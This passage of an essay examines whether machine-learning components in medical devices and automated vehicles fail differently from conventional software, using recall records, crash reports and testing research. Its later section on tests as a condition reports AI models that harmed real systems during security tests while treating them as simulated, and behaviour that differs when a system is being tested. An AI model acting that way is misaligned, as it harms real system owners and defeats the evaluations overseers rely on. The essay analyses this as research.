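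David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University reviewed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. About two-thirds described a hazard that could have caused harm, and 16% described actual harm. In some, the software worked as intended but the user drew the wrong conclusion. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes people who used a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor reported a normal rhythm, and some users delayed going to hospital. The monitor was not intended to detect heart attacks and could not do so.

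A clearer warning might have helped these people, but retraining the model would not have. The case supports judging the whole system, including the person who reads the result. The same failure could also have happened with a heart monitor that had no learned component.

### A record that could show a difference

A report form designed for single incidents is likely to miss some failures of learned components. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk, but nobody can tell that from one patient's report.

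An invented example shows how a serious failure could stay hidden in this way. A hospital uses a program to look for bleeding in 10,000 brain scans a year, 100 of which show a bleed. The manufacturer has stated that the program misses 5% of bleeds, so the hospital expects about five misses a year. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the program begins to miss 15% of bleeds, or about 15 a year. Each miss looks like the kind of error the manufacturer had already disclosed. Only someone who counts all the bleeds and misses, before and after the change, will notice that the rate has tripled.

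The ticket machine that rejects a valid ticket on 29 February is different, because one such rejection proves that its program has a fault. But some conventional products are more like the bleed detector. A programmed alarm on a heart monitor also misses some events and raises some false alarms, and a gradual change in its performance could go unnoticed for the same reason.

Detecting such changes would require manufacturers to report totals as well as incidents. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers state each quarter whether they have significantly changed the training data and whether the conditions of use have changed. They also want checks on whether similar patients receive similar results, and separate results for different groups of patients. Baselines for such comparisons are often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical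 Devices* found no reported bias assessment for 91% of the devices it examined. If a manufacturer has not published how well a device worked for older women when it was new, outsiders cannot tell whether it now works worse for them.

Totals would show that a device had got worse, but the question of kind depends on the cause. A useful recall record would first identify the part at fault, whether it was the learned component, ordinary code, hardware or the instructions for use. It would also describe how the failing inputs compared with the training and test data, and what engineers found when they investigated. For the bleed detector, a good entry might look like this:

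- **Part at fault:** the trained model. The surrounding code met its requirements.
- **Conditions:** 90% of the extra misses came from the new scanner, and the training set contained no images from it.
- **Cause:** engineers reproduced the misses from stored scans. The images have a finer texture than older ones, and smoothing them restored most of the lost accuracy.
- **Remedy:** the manufacturer added 2,000 scans from the new machine and retrained the model.
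- **Effect on other cases:** the miss rate on the new scanner fell to 5%, and the rate on the old one rose from 5% to 6%.

Under the present system, the recall entry could be as short as "software design" and "software update".

Researchers could test the competing views with several hundred entries like this. The bleed detector would support the view that these are ordinary design faults, because its engineers found a condition they could describe in a sentence and might have included in the requirements. Evidence for a new kind of failure would include many entries in which engineers could reproduce a failure but could not name a missing requirement, an unusual condition or a defect in the data. It would also include evidence that retraining damages correct behaviour more often than patches to conventional software do.

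Researchers would need the same information about conventional devices, preferably ones that do the same job. Some products analyse heart rhythms with programmed rules and others with trained models, so a researcher could compare the two over the same years and in similar hospitals. Reviewers should classify the causes without knowing the type of product, as far as the descriptions allow. Otherwise they might attribute similar events to a strange statistical failure in a trained model and a missing requirement in a rule-based product.

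Manufacturers probably already have much of the evidence in their files. Chen and colleagues recommend that future studies use internal company data and interviews with developers. This would be faster than waiting for the FDA to change its forms, but companies have obvious reasons to refuse, and those that agreed might be the ones with the best records.

Even complete files would contain only the failures that somebody noticed. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical program for sorting emergency patients whose advice is so unhelpful that doctors start to ignore it. The doctors have no particular reason to report this as a malfunction, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

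## What crashes and recalls of automated vehicles show

Automated cars record what their sensors detected and how the software responded. These recordings can show whether a learned model produced a wrong output, whether the code around it misused the output, or whether engineers had specified the wrong behaviour. Manufacturers rarely publish them, so the best evidence comes from a few crashes that outsiders investigated.

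### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show and was looking down until about a second before the impact.

In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's part in the crash. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

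| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
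| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road. Each time her label changed, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.

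Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict their movement only if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, concludes that the software could have no rule for avoiding a moving object regardless of what the object was.

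Such a rule would have had time to work. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. It was about 110 metres from the woman when the radar first detected her, and about 50 metres away when the software changed her label to "bicycle".

If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software also suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried about false alarms. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, leaving hard braking to the operator. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

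The changing labels probably came from a trained model, as they do in most such systems, although the NTSB does not describe how Uber built this one. The rule that discarded the history was ordinary program logic. The treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks and the limits on emergency braking were decisions about what the car should do. After the crash, Uber changed the path prediction to use the history and allowed automatic braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, neither of which required a perfect classifier.

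In its *Highway Accident Report*, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for removing a second operator and rarely checking on the remaining one. The learned component may well have contributed, but the Tempe crash is mostly a case of ordinary design faults in a system that could not handle a wrong label.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

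Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its recall report, it blamed the collision detection subsystem, which had classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The remedy was a software update. In January 2024, Cruise published findings by engineers at the consultancy Exponent that the software had placed the woman beside the car when she was in front of it. Her legs were visible to a side camera, but the software did not keep tracking her.

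Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump, and supporters of judging the whole system rely on simple fallbacks like this one. In this case the fallback did much of the harm. A perception error, possibly a learned component's mistake, triggered it. Nothing required the car to confirm that nobody was underneath before it moved, an omission that any engineer can understand.

### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

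Most of the public evidence on Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is in its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The table gives the defect in each of eight recalls. The details come from Waymo's reports for the first six and, for the two in November 2026, from *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

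| Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle would move | Software update |
| June 2024 | 672 | Possible collision with a pole when four conditions occur together | Software and map updates |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still shows its stop signals | Software update |
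| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones and driving through at speed | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them | No fix yet; Waymo has stopped freeway trips |
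| November 2026 | 4,488 | Poor response to people directing traffic by hand | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The number of vehicles listed in each report mainly reflects the fleet's growth. In all six reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect, as expected when every car runs the same software.

The first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that one of the company's cars hit the pickup and that a second hit it several minutes later. Two human drivers would be unlikely to misjudge the pickup in the same way. The Waymo cars shared software and made the same mistake in the same unusual conditions, so this was a systematic failure in the ordinary sense.

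It is harder to tell which part of the software was responsible. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), on the pole recall, lists four conditions that all had to be true for the car to hit the pole: the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The damage score may have come from a trained model, but the hard edge was missing from the map. Waymo corrected the software and the map.

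*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers the collisions with chains and gates, is less specific about the cause. Waymo and NHTSA together had identified 16 collisions, and Waymo attributed them to how the car detected the object or how it responded. The flooding report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is clearer. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Detection had worked, so the fault was probably in the choice of response or in the requirement behind it.

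The recall concerning manual traffic control is the least understood. According to Claims Journal, it came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the software dropped the instruction at that point, the fault would resemble Uber's discarded tracking history, but the public accounts do not give enough detail to tell whether it did.

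### School buses

Waymo's most informative filing concerns school buses. US drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove off.

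This resembles the change-impact faults in Wallace and Kuhn's medical device records. Waymo did not disclose whether the new method involved retraining a model or rewriting a rule, and the car would have behaved the same way in either case. If a model was retrained, this would be evidence that retraining can disturb behaviour that used to be correct, whereas if programmers rewrote a rule, it would be an ordinary regression.

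Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated the software on all affected cars so that waiting for a stopped school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions another violation on 1 December, when all affected cars should have had it.

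*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly stopped the car and its question was reasonable, so the immediate mistake was the assistant's, but the design allowed one wrong answer to send the car past the bus.

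In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That alone does not prove that the update failed to correct the original fault, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, much less than the period afterwards. The January case also shows that the same behaviour can have a different cause.

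An incident rate would be more useful than a count, but outsiders cannot calculate one. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the total number of incidents is marked confidential in NHTSA's document. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls also raise the question of whether an update worked. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane.

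Waymo attributed the defect to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the software recognised the construction zone but gave more weight to another hazard, engineers could change how it ranks the two. If it failed to recognise the zone, they would probably need to improve a perception model, and retraining may not correct every case. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

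Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents, and three more followed on 9 November, according to Rivers. Soon afterwards another car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It was working on a remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November, and Rivers reported on 30 November that there was still no fix.

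The recurrence gives some support to the view that learned components fail in a new way, because Waymo had studied 13 events and updated every car without removing the behaviour. But "closed lane" covers many arrangements of signs, cones and barriers, and a programmed rule for them could easily be incomplete too. The autumn failures might have the same cause as the spring ones, or they might come from a situation that nobody had considered in the first update.

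### Naming a behaviour or naming a cause

All six of Waymo's reports have a field headed "Description of the Cause", which Waymo left empty in three and filled with "NR", for "not reported", in the other three. Waymo does not mention training data or identify a component as learned in any of the reports. NHTSA's categories add little. The agency filed the flooding recall under autonomous driving in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and added only the word "software" when it acknowledged the construction-zone recall.

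The faults behind two recalls of conventional car software were more specific. In 2016 General Motors recalled about 3.6 million US vehicles because certain driving conditions could make the airbag controller's software start a diagnostic test. If the vehicle crashed during the test, the front airbags and seat-belt tensioners would not work. In 2017 Fiat Chrysler recalled more than a million Ram pickups because a hard knock to the underside could make the software wrongly register a sensor failure and disable the side airbags and belt tensioners that protect people in a rollover.

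Both companies described how a trigger led to a wrong step in the software, and how that step led to the dangerous result. An engineer could write a test from either description. For the Ram, the test would simulate the knock and check that the software still treats the sensor as working. The description "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" is not specific enough for an equally precise test.

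Waymo's filings, though, vary in how much they explain. The flooding report describes only a behaviour, and the report on gates doesn't specify whether detection or response was at fault. The towing and pole reports give the conditions for a failure but don't explain the wrong prediction or the low damage score. The school-bus report includes all three steps: the new prediction method, the wrong calculation it caused about blocking the bus, and the car driving off. Although its cause field is empty, this report is about as informative as the two conventional filings.

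So Waymo's engineers can sometimes explain a failure in words. They may also have been able to explain the failures for which the field was left empty, since a company has legal and commercial reasons to disclose as little as it can. Conventional filings can also be vague, as many of Wallace and Kuhn's medical records were. The comparison shows that a useful explanation can fit into a recall report, but two well-chosen conventional examples don't show that conventional recalls usually contain one.

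### A good record with unexplained failures

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through that June, according to the company's own analysis. The result depends on Waymo's choice of comparison, but the difference would be important even if it were somewhat smaller.

A few serious faults barely change such a figure. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, so that Waymo's cars had 180. The accounts of the freeway recalls describe 24 entries into construction zones or closed lanes in 2026 and report no injuries, so these events add nothing to the 180. Even if each one had injured a road worker, the total would be 204, which is still about 80% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers would have had.

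The average also combines very different situations. An automated car can avoid many common crashes on city streets by keeping its distance and removing the risk of a drunk driver. In the average, this would outweigh a fault that appears only beside certain freeway cones, but the fault would still endanger people working behind them. It is also likely to recur in every car that meets the same cones, as happened with seven cars on 18 May.

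The 82% figure also describes past software. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault into a fleet that had already driven many miles, and another release could introduce a similar fault. Showing a low death rate also takes far more miles than showing a low injury rate, because deaths are much rarer.

The 82% figure is an average, so it cannot show whether the remaining failures are ordinary design faults. A fleet with a different kind of failure could have the same rate. None of this makes the figure wrong, and a passenger choosing between a Waymo car and a human driver has good reason to care more about the average than about the cause of each failure.

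### What a filing would need to disclose

A more useful recall report would start with a timeline like the NTSB's for Tempe. For a typical incident, the timeline would list what the sensors recorded, what the software identified, how it predicted other road users would move and what commands it sent to the car. It would also mark which of these steps used a trained model.

Engineers could then replay the incident, correcting one step at a time. In the case of the cars that drove between the cones, they could give the planning software a correct label for the construction zone. If the simulated car still entered the lane, a perception error could not be the whole explanation. If it stopped, a correct label was enough to prevent the failure, and engineers could look for the reason the model had missed the zone. More than one correction might prevent the same failure. In Tempe, keeping the tracking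 history might have prevented the crash even with the labels unchanged, and a steady, correct label might also have been enough.

The rest of the recall report could follow the sample entry for the bleed detector in the previous section. Waymo would also have to disclose whether it had changed a rule, a map or a trained model, and how often its cars encountered the situation before and after the update. Twelve citations involving school buses would suggest a much higher failure rate if the cars encountered 500 stopped buses than if they encountered 50,000. Waymo appears to have some of this information, since its recall report mentions an analysis of increased rates of passing school buses.

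Regulators can ask for more than the standard form contains. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) while investigating the extent of the school-bus problem and any similar incidents. Regulators would also need to check the answers. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and admitted in 2024 to filing a false report. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and used it to build its timeline.

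## Whether tests can find the failures

The failures in the recall and crash records all got past the tests that manufacturers ran before release. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their chance of finding a fault depends largely on how many conditions must coincide for it to cause a failure. A modest set of well-chosen tests will find most faults if one or two conditions are usually enough. If a failure depends on thousands of inputs at once, testers will find it only by luck or with a method that does not work through conditions one by one.

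### The interaction rule

The best figures for conventional software come from 109 medical device recalls whose records were detailed enough for Wallace and Kuhn to count the conditions that triggered the failure. One ventilator, for example, could fail under a combination of two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. Wallace and Kuhn concluded that testing every pair of settings could have found 98% of the faults. Only three faults needed more than two conditions. The most complicated was in a pump and needed four: the pump had given a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the time setting, and the battery was charged.

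Three years later, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, gave the figure as 97%, which fits three exceptions in 109. They compared it with figures for other software, using 329 error reports from a NASA system for handling scientific data and earlier counts for a web browser and a web server. No failure in any of these needed more than six conditions. The data did not support their expectation that faults in released products would be harder to trigger than faults in software still under development. They count Ariane 5 as a single-condition failure, because a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's was enough to cause it.

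One or two factors trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, no failure in thousands of reports involved more than six variables.

The rule summarizes observations, and the medical data behind it have a large gap. Wallace and Kuhn could not count the conditions for the other 233 of the 342 faults they classified. Failures with simple triggers are easier to describe, so the uncounted ones may well have more complicated triggers. If all 233 needed three or more conditions, testing pairs would have found only 31% of the 342 faults. That assumption is extreme, but Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also cite a study of an expert system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft.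 Testing all pairs of inputs found only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

### Covering every pair

A device with 20 inputs, each with ten settings, has 10²⁰ possible combinations, and testing them all would take about three million years at a million tests a second. But it has only 19,000 pairs of settings, because there are 190 ways to choose two inputs and 100 ways to set each two. Every test sets all 20 inputs and therefore covers 190 pairs. If no tests overlapped, 100 would cover every pair. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that needs 180.

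A smaller, invented example shows how this works. A ventilator with three two-way settings has eight combinations, and four tests cover every pair.

| Test | Altitude setting | Flow | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | low | charged |
| 2 | 0 m | high | low |
| 3 | 1,000 m | low | low |
| 4 | 1,000 m | high | charged |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. Test 1 would expose a fault that occurs only when altitude is zero and flow is low. The tests would miss a fault that also required a low battery, because none of them combines all three conditions.

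If each input has *v* settings, covering every combination of settings for any *t* inputs takes at least *v*ᵗ tests. For ten settings and four inputs at a time, the minimum is 10,000, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice, which a computer can generate and run.

They also describe two limits of the method. An input such as pressure has a continuous range, so testers have to divide it into classes and assume the software treats every value in a class alike. The method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

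### From pixels to scenes

A model that takes camera images has far more inputs than a ventilator. Even a 28-by-28 greyscale picture has 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels. Covering every pair of pixel values would take at least 256², or 65,536, images. A computer could process those quickly, but they would be nearly useless as tests. A program that covered the pairs efficiently would set each pixel without regard for what the picture showed, so most of the images would look like static and a tester could not say what the right answer was for any of them.

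Researchers at NIST and elsewhere therefore count combinations of features that describe the image. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used these combinations to define a measure for comparing two data sets. The comparison of aeroplane images from Northern and Southern California, described earlier, came from their work. The training data of the model that lost accuracy lacked 12% of the feature pairs in the new images.

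Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones, a simple case of distribution shift because the test images differed from the training images in one known way. They described each image by four features: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and its position on a map that another network had learned from the data. Then they compared the feature pairs in the upright and rotated images.

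| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues point to the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. A tester would expect the last column to be the one that matters, because it measures how much of the new data the network had never seen. It corresponds to the 12% in the aeroplane study. But it hardly changes after the first 15 degrees, while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues also found that the correlation disappeared without the learned map. The two experiments therefore agree less well than they appear to, and the result depends heavily on the choice of features.

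The measure helped to pick out hard images. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 18% of images that contained a feature pair unseen in training and on 49% of the others. But covering the pairs gave little assurance, because the network was still wrong on about half of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training.

A frozen network gives the same output for the same pixels, but two photographs of "a dark, upright figure at dusk" can produce different results because a list of scene features leaves out most of what the camera records. The ventilator's testers, by contrast, can control every setting on the device.

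The number of factors counted in a failure also depends on how many conditions the investigator lists. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck that was crossing a road in Florida. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, counts two factors, the white truck and the bright sky. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* counts four for the same crash because it includes the truck's height and its angle relative to the car. Both counts are below six, but an investigator could also add the speed, the camera's exposure and the markings on the trailer.

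In his slides, Kuhn asks whether the interaction rule holds for autonomous systems and leaves the question open, but according to the NIST page, testing combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance because nearly all failures involve at most six. Most of the evidence for that limit comes from conventional software, and the same page describes the testing of neural networks as an unsolved problem. It does list some encouraging work, including a 2023 experiment on automated driving by Klück, Li and colleagues. In that experiment, covering combinations of three conditions found every type of fault they were looking for, while random testing and a search-based method did not do so in every run.

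In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) applied pairs of changes to road images and fed the altered images to two networks that predict a car's steering angle. These images activated more neurons than images generated by an earlier tool. The study did not count steering errors, and neuron coverage has proved a poor guide to such errors.

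### Adversarial examples

The clearest evidence that a learned failure can depend on very many inputs at once comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The paper explains such failures as the sum of many tiny effects.

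Suppose a detector multiplies each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour image by a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001, adds the results to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. A clear picture of a pedestrian scores 10. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by one brightness level out of 256, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by about 15, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.04, so a tester who added random noise could work for years without finding this failure.

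No small group of pixels triggers the failure, either. The attacker could undo a quarter of the changes and the detector would still miss the pedestrian. Real networks have many layers and are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in much the same way when the changes are this small.

This is strong evidence that the interaction rule does not hold at the level of pixels. It is weaker evidence about failures on the road, where nothing adjusts 150,000 numbers in the worst possible direction. Conventional software also has faults that ordinary use would almost never trigger and that attackers find by looking for unusual inputs. Critics of coverage measures have argued that most possible combinations of values inside a network correspond to adversarial inputs, so covering them has little to do with normal use. Cody and colleagues reply that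 their measure avoids this problem because it compares only images that occur naturally. The reply is fair, but a measure limited to such images does not help against an attacker.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also score equally well on the same test and then behave differently on other inputs. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both scored 99% on new digits at 15 degrees. On digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first was right about 73% of the time and the second about 85%. The gap is not very surprising, because the second network was trained on more varied data, including digits at 30 degrees.

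D'Amour and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models in a set had nearly equal scores on the usual test images, but their scores differed more on harder ones. For example, some models that detected eye disease differed much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because the training data and the test do not determine which of many possible models the developers get.

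Conventional software has a similar problem. Two teams can write programs that pass the same tests but disagree on an input nobody tried. But a programmer can compare the two programs and find the line where they differ, and a company doesn't usually rewrite its whole program for each release. Developers may retrain a learned component several times a year. Each time, they can get a model with the same score but different failures, so they need to repeat the difficult tests as well as the usual one.

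### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Newer models cope well on average with moderate changes to their inputs, and researchers can predict their average performance quite accurately. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five models, including one that recognises traffic signs and one that finds objects in road scenes. They altered the inputs in several ways at once, for example by darkening and blurring an image, with five levels of severity for each change. If the changes acted independently, a model that is right 90% of the time with one change and 80% with another would be right 72% of the time with both (0.9 × 0.8).

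Changes often interact, so the team ran all the tests with one or two changes and trained a simple model on the results to predict the rest. For combinations of three or four changes, the predicted average accuracy was within 7% of the true figure. The largest error was about 11 percentage points, in a group of tests where all three changes were severe. This seems to support the interaction rule, since tests of one and two changes contained most of the information about the larger combinations.

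The results are different for individual inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about photographs. It took 1,500 questions and altered the photograph in 20 ways (five types of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the wording in another 20, such as adding typing errors. It then tried all 400 combinations of an altered photograph with an altered question. The accuracy of the newest model, Qwen3-VL, fell slightly, from 75.6% on the original questions to 73.0% on the combined versions.

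Wan and Wang then picked out the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 versions with a single change. An engineer might reasonably consider these safe. The two Qwen models answered fewer than 0.6% of the versions with combined changes incorrectly, but 26% to 29% of the questions had at least one such failure. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread characters in the question each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

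These failures were mostly repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran the failed cases from the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable correct answers became failures. Another AI model had graded most of the answers, but when Wan and Wang manually checked 71 of the more doubtful failures, they upheld at least 80%.

They also tried pairwise testing, the method that would have worked well for the medical devices. They treated the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength as four separate factors, and used 25 tests to cover every pair of values across the factors. On average, these tests found a failure in 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions that had at least one. Testing the strongest changes first raised this to 65% to 68% with the same number of tests, and using an order learned from other models' failures raised it to about 80%.

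The 97% for medical devices is not directly comparable, because Wan and Wang had already removed every question that failed with a single change. According to Kuhn's slides, a single factor caused about 65% of the device faults. Testing pairs of factors would have found roughly nine in ten of the rest, so the gap is still large.

However, the number of conditions again depends on what counts as a factor. If the altered photograph is one factor and the altered question is another, each of these failures has two conditions, and covering all pairs requires all 400 combinations. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, the same failure can have up to four conditions, and 25 tests cover all pairs but miss many of the failures. Neither count includes the original photograph and question, although they determine whether the change from "black" to "brown" happens.

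Testers who divide inputs into classes assume that a system handles all members of a class alike. The experiment also breaks this assumption, since "typing errors, strength 3" covers a group of inputs, and the model may handle some of them and not others. A stronger typing-error setting put the errors in different places rather than only adding more to the weaker version. For one Qwen model, lowering the text change one step from its maximum exposed more than half of the failures that the strongest combinations had missed.

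The two 2026 studies are compatible because they measure different things. Arif and colleagues can predict how many traffic signs a model will misread in dark, blurred images, but not which ones. An accurate average is useful to a driver but not enough for an engineer who wants to remove the failures before release. Wan and Wang also studied only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models of 2026 or to a specialised pedestrian detector.

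### When the test is one of the conditions

Software can also behave differently because someone is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

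By the usual count, this failure was simple because it needed only a few conditions. But the laboratory procedure held those conditions fixed, so repeating the test would never have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads.

People at Volkswagen had programmed the difference. In a general-purpose AI model, which follows written instructions and can do many kinds of tasks, a similar difference could arise from training without anyone intending it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence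 that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal this.

The misconfigured test was an ordinary human mistake, and a properly isolated network would have prevented the harm whatever the models did. The incidents show that models harmed real systems after being told they were in a simulation, but not that they would have behaved better if they had not been told this. Finding out would require giving the same models the same tasks in a sealed environment and telling them that the systems were real.

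An investigator could read Volkswagen's code, find the branch that checked the steering wheel and ask which requirement it served. A model trained on text has no such branch, and almost any detail could make a test look artificial to it, such as an implausible company name or a task that is too tidy. As with scene features, testers can vary only the details they think of.

Even a pedestrian detector, which receives no instructions and has nothing comparable to a belief about being tested, can show a milder version of the problem. It may do well in tests on simulated images and badly on real ones.

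### Counting conditions for learned components

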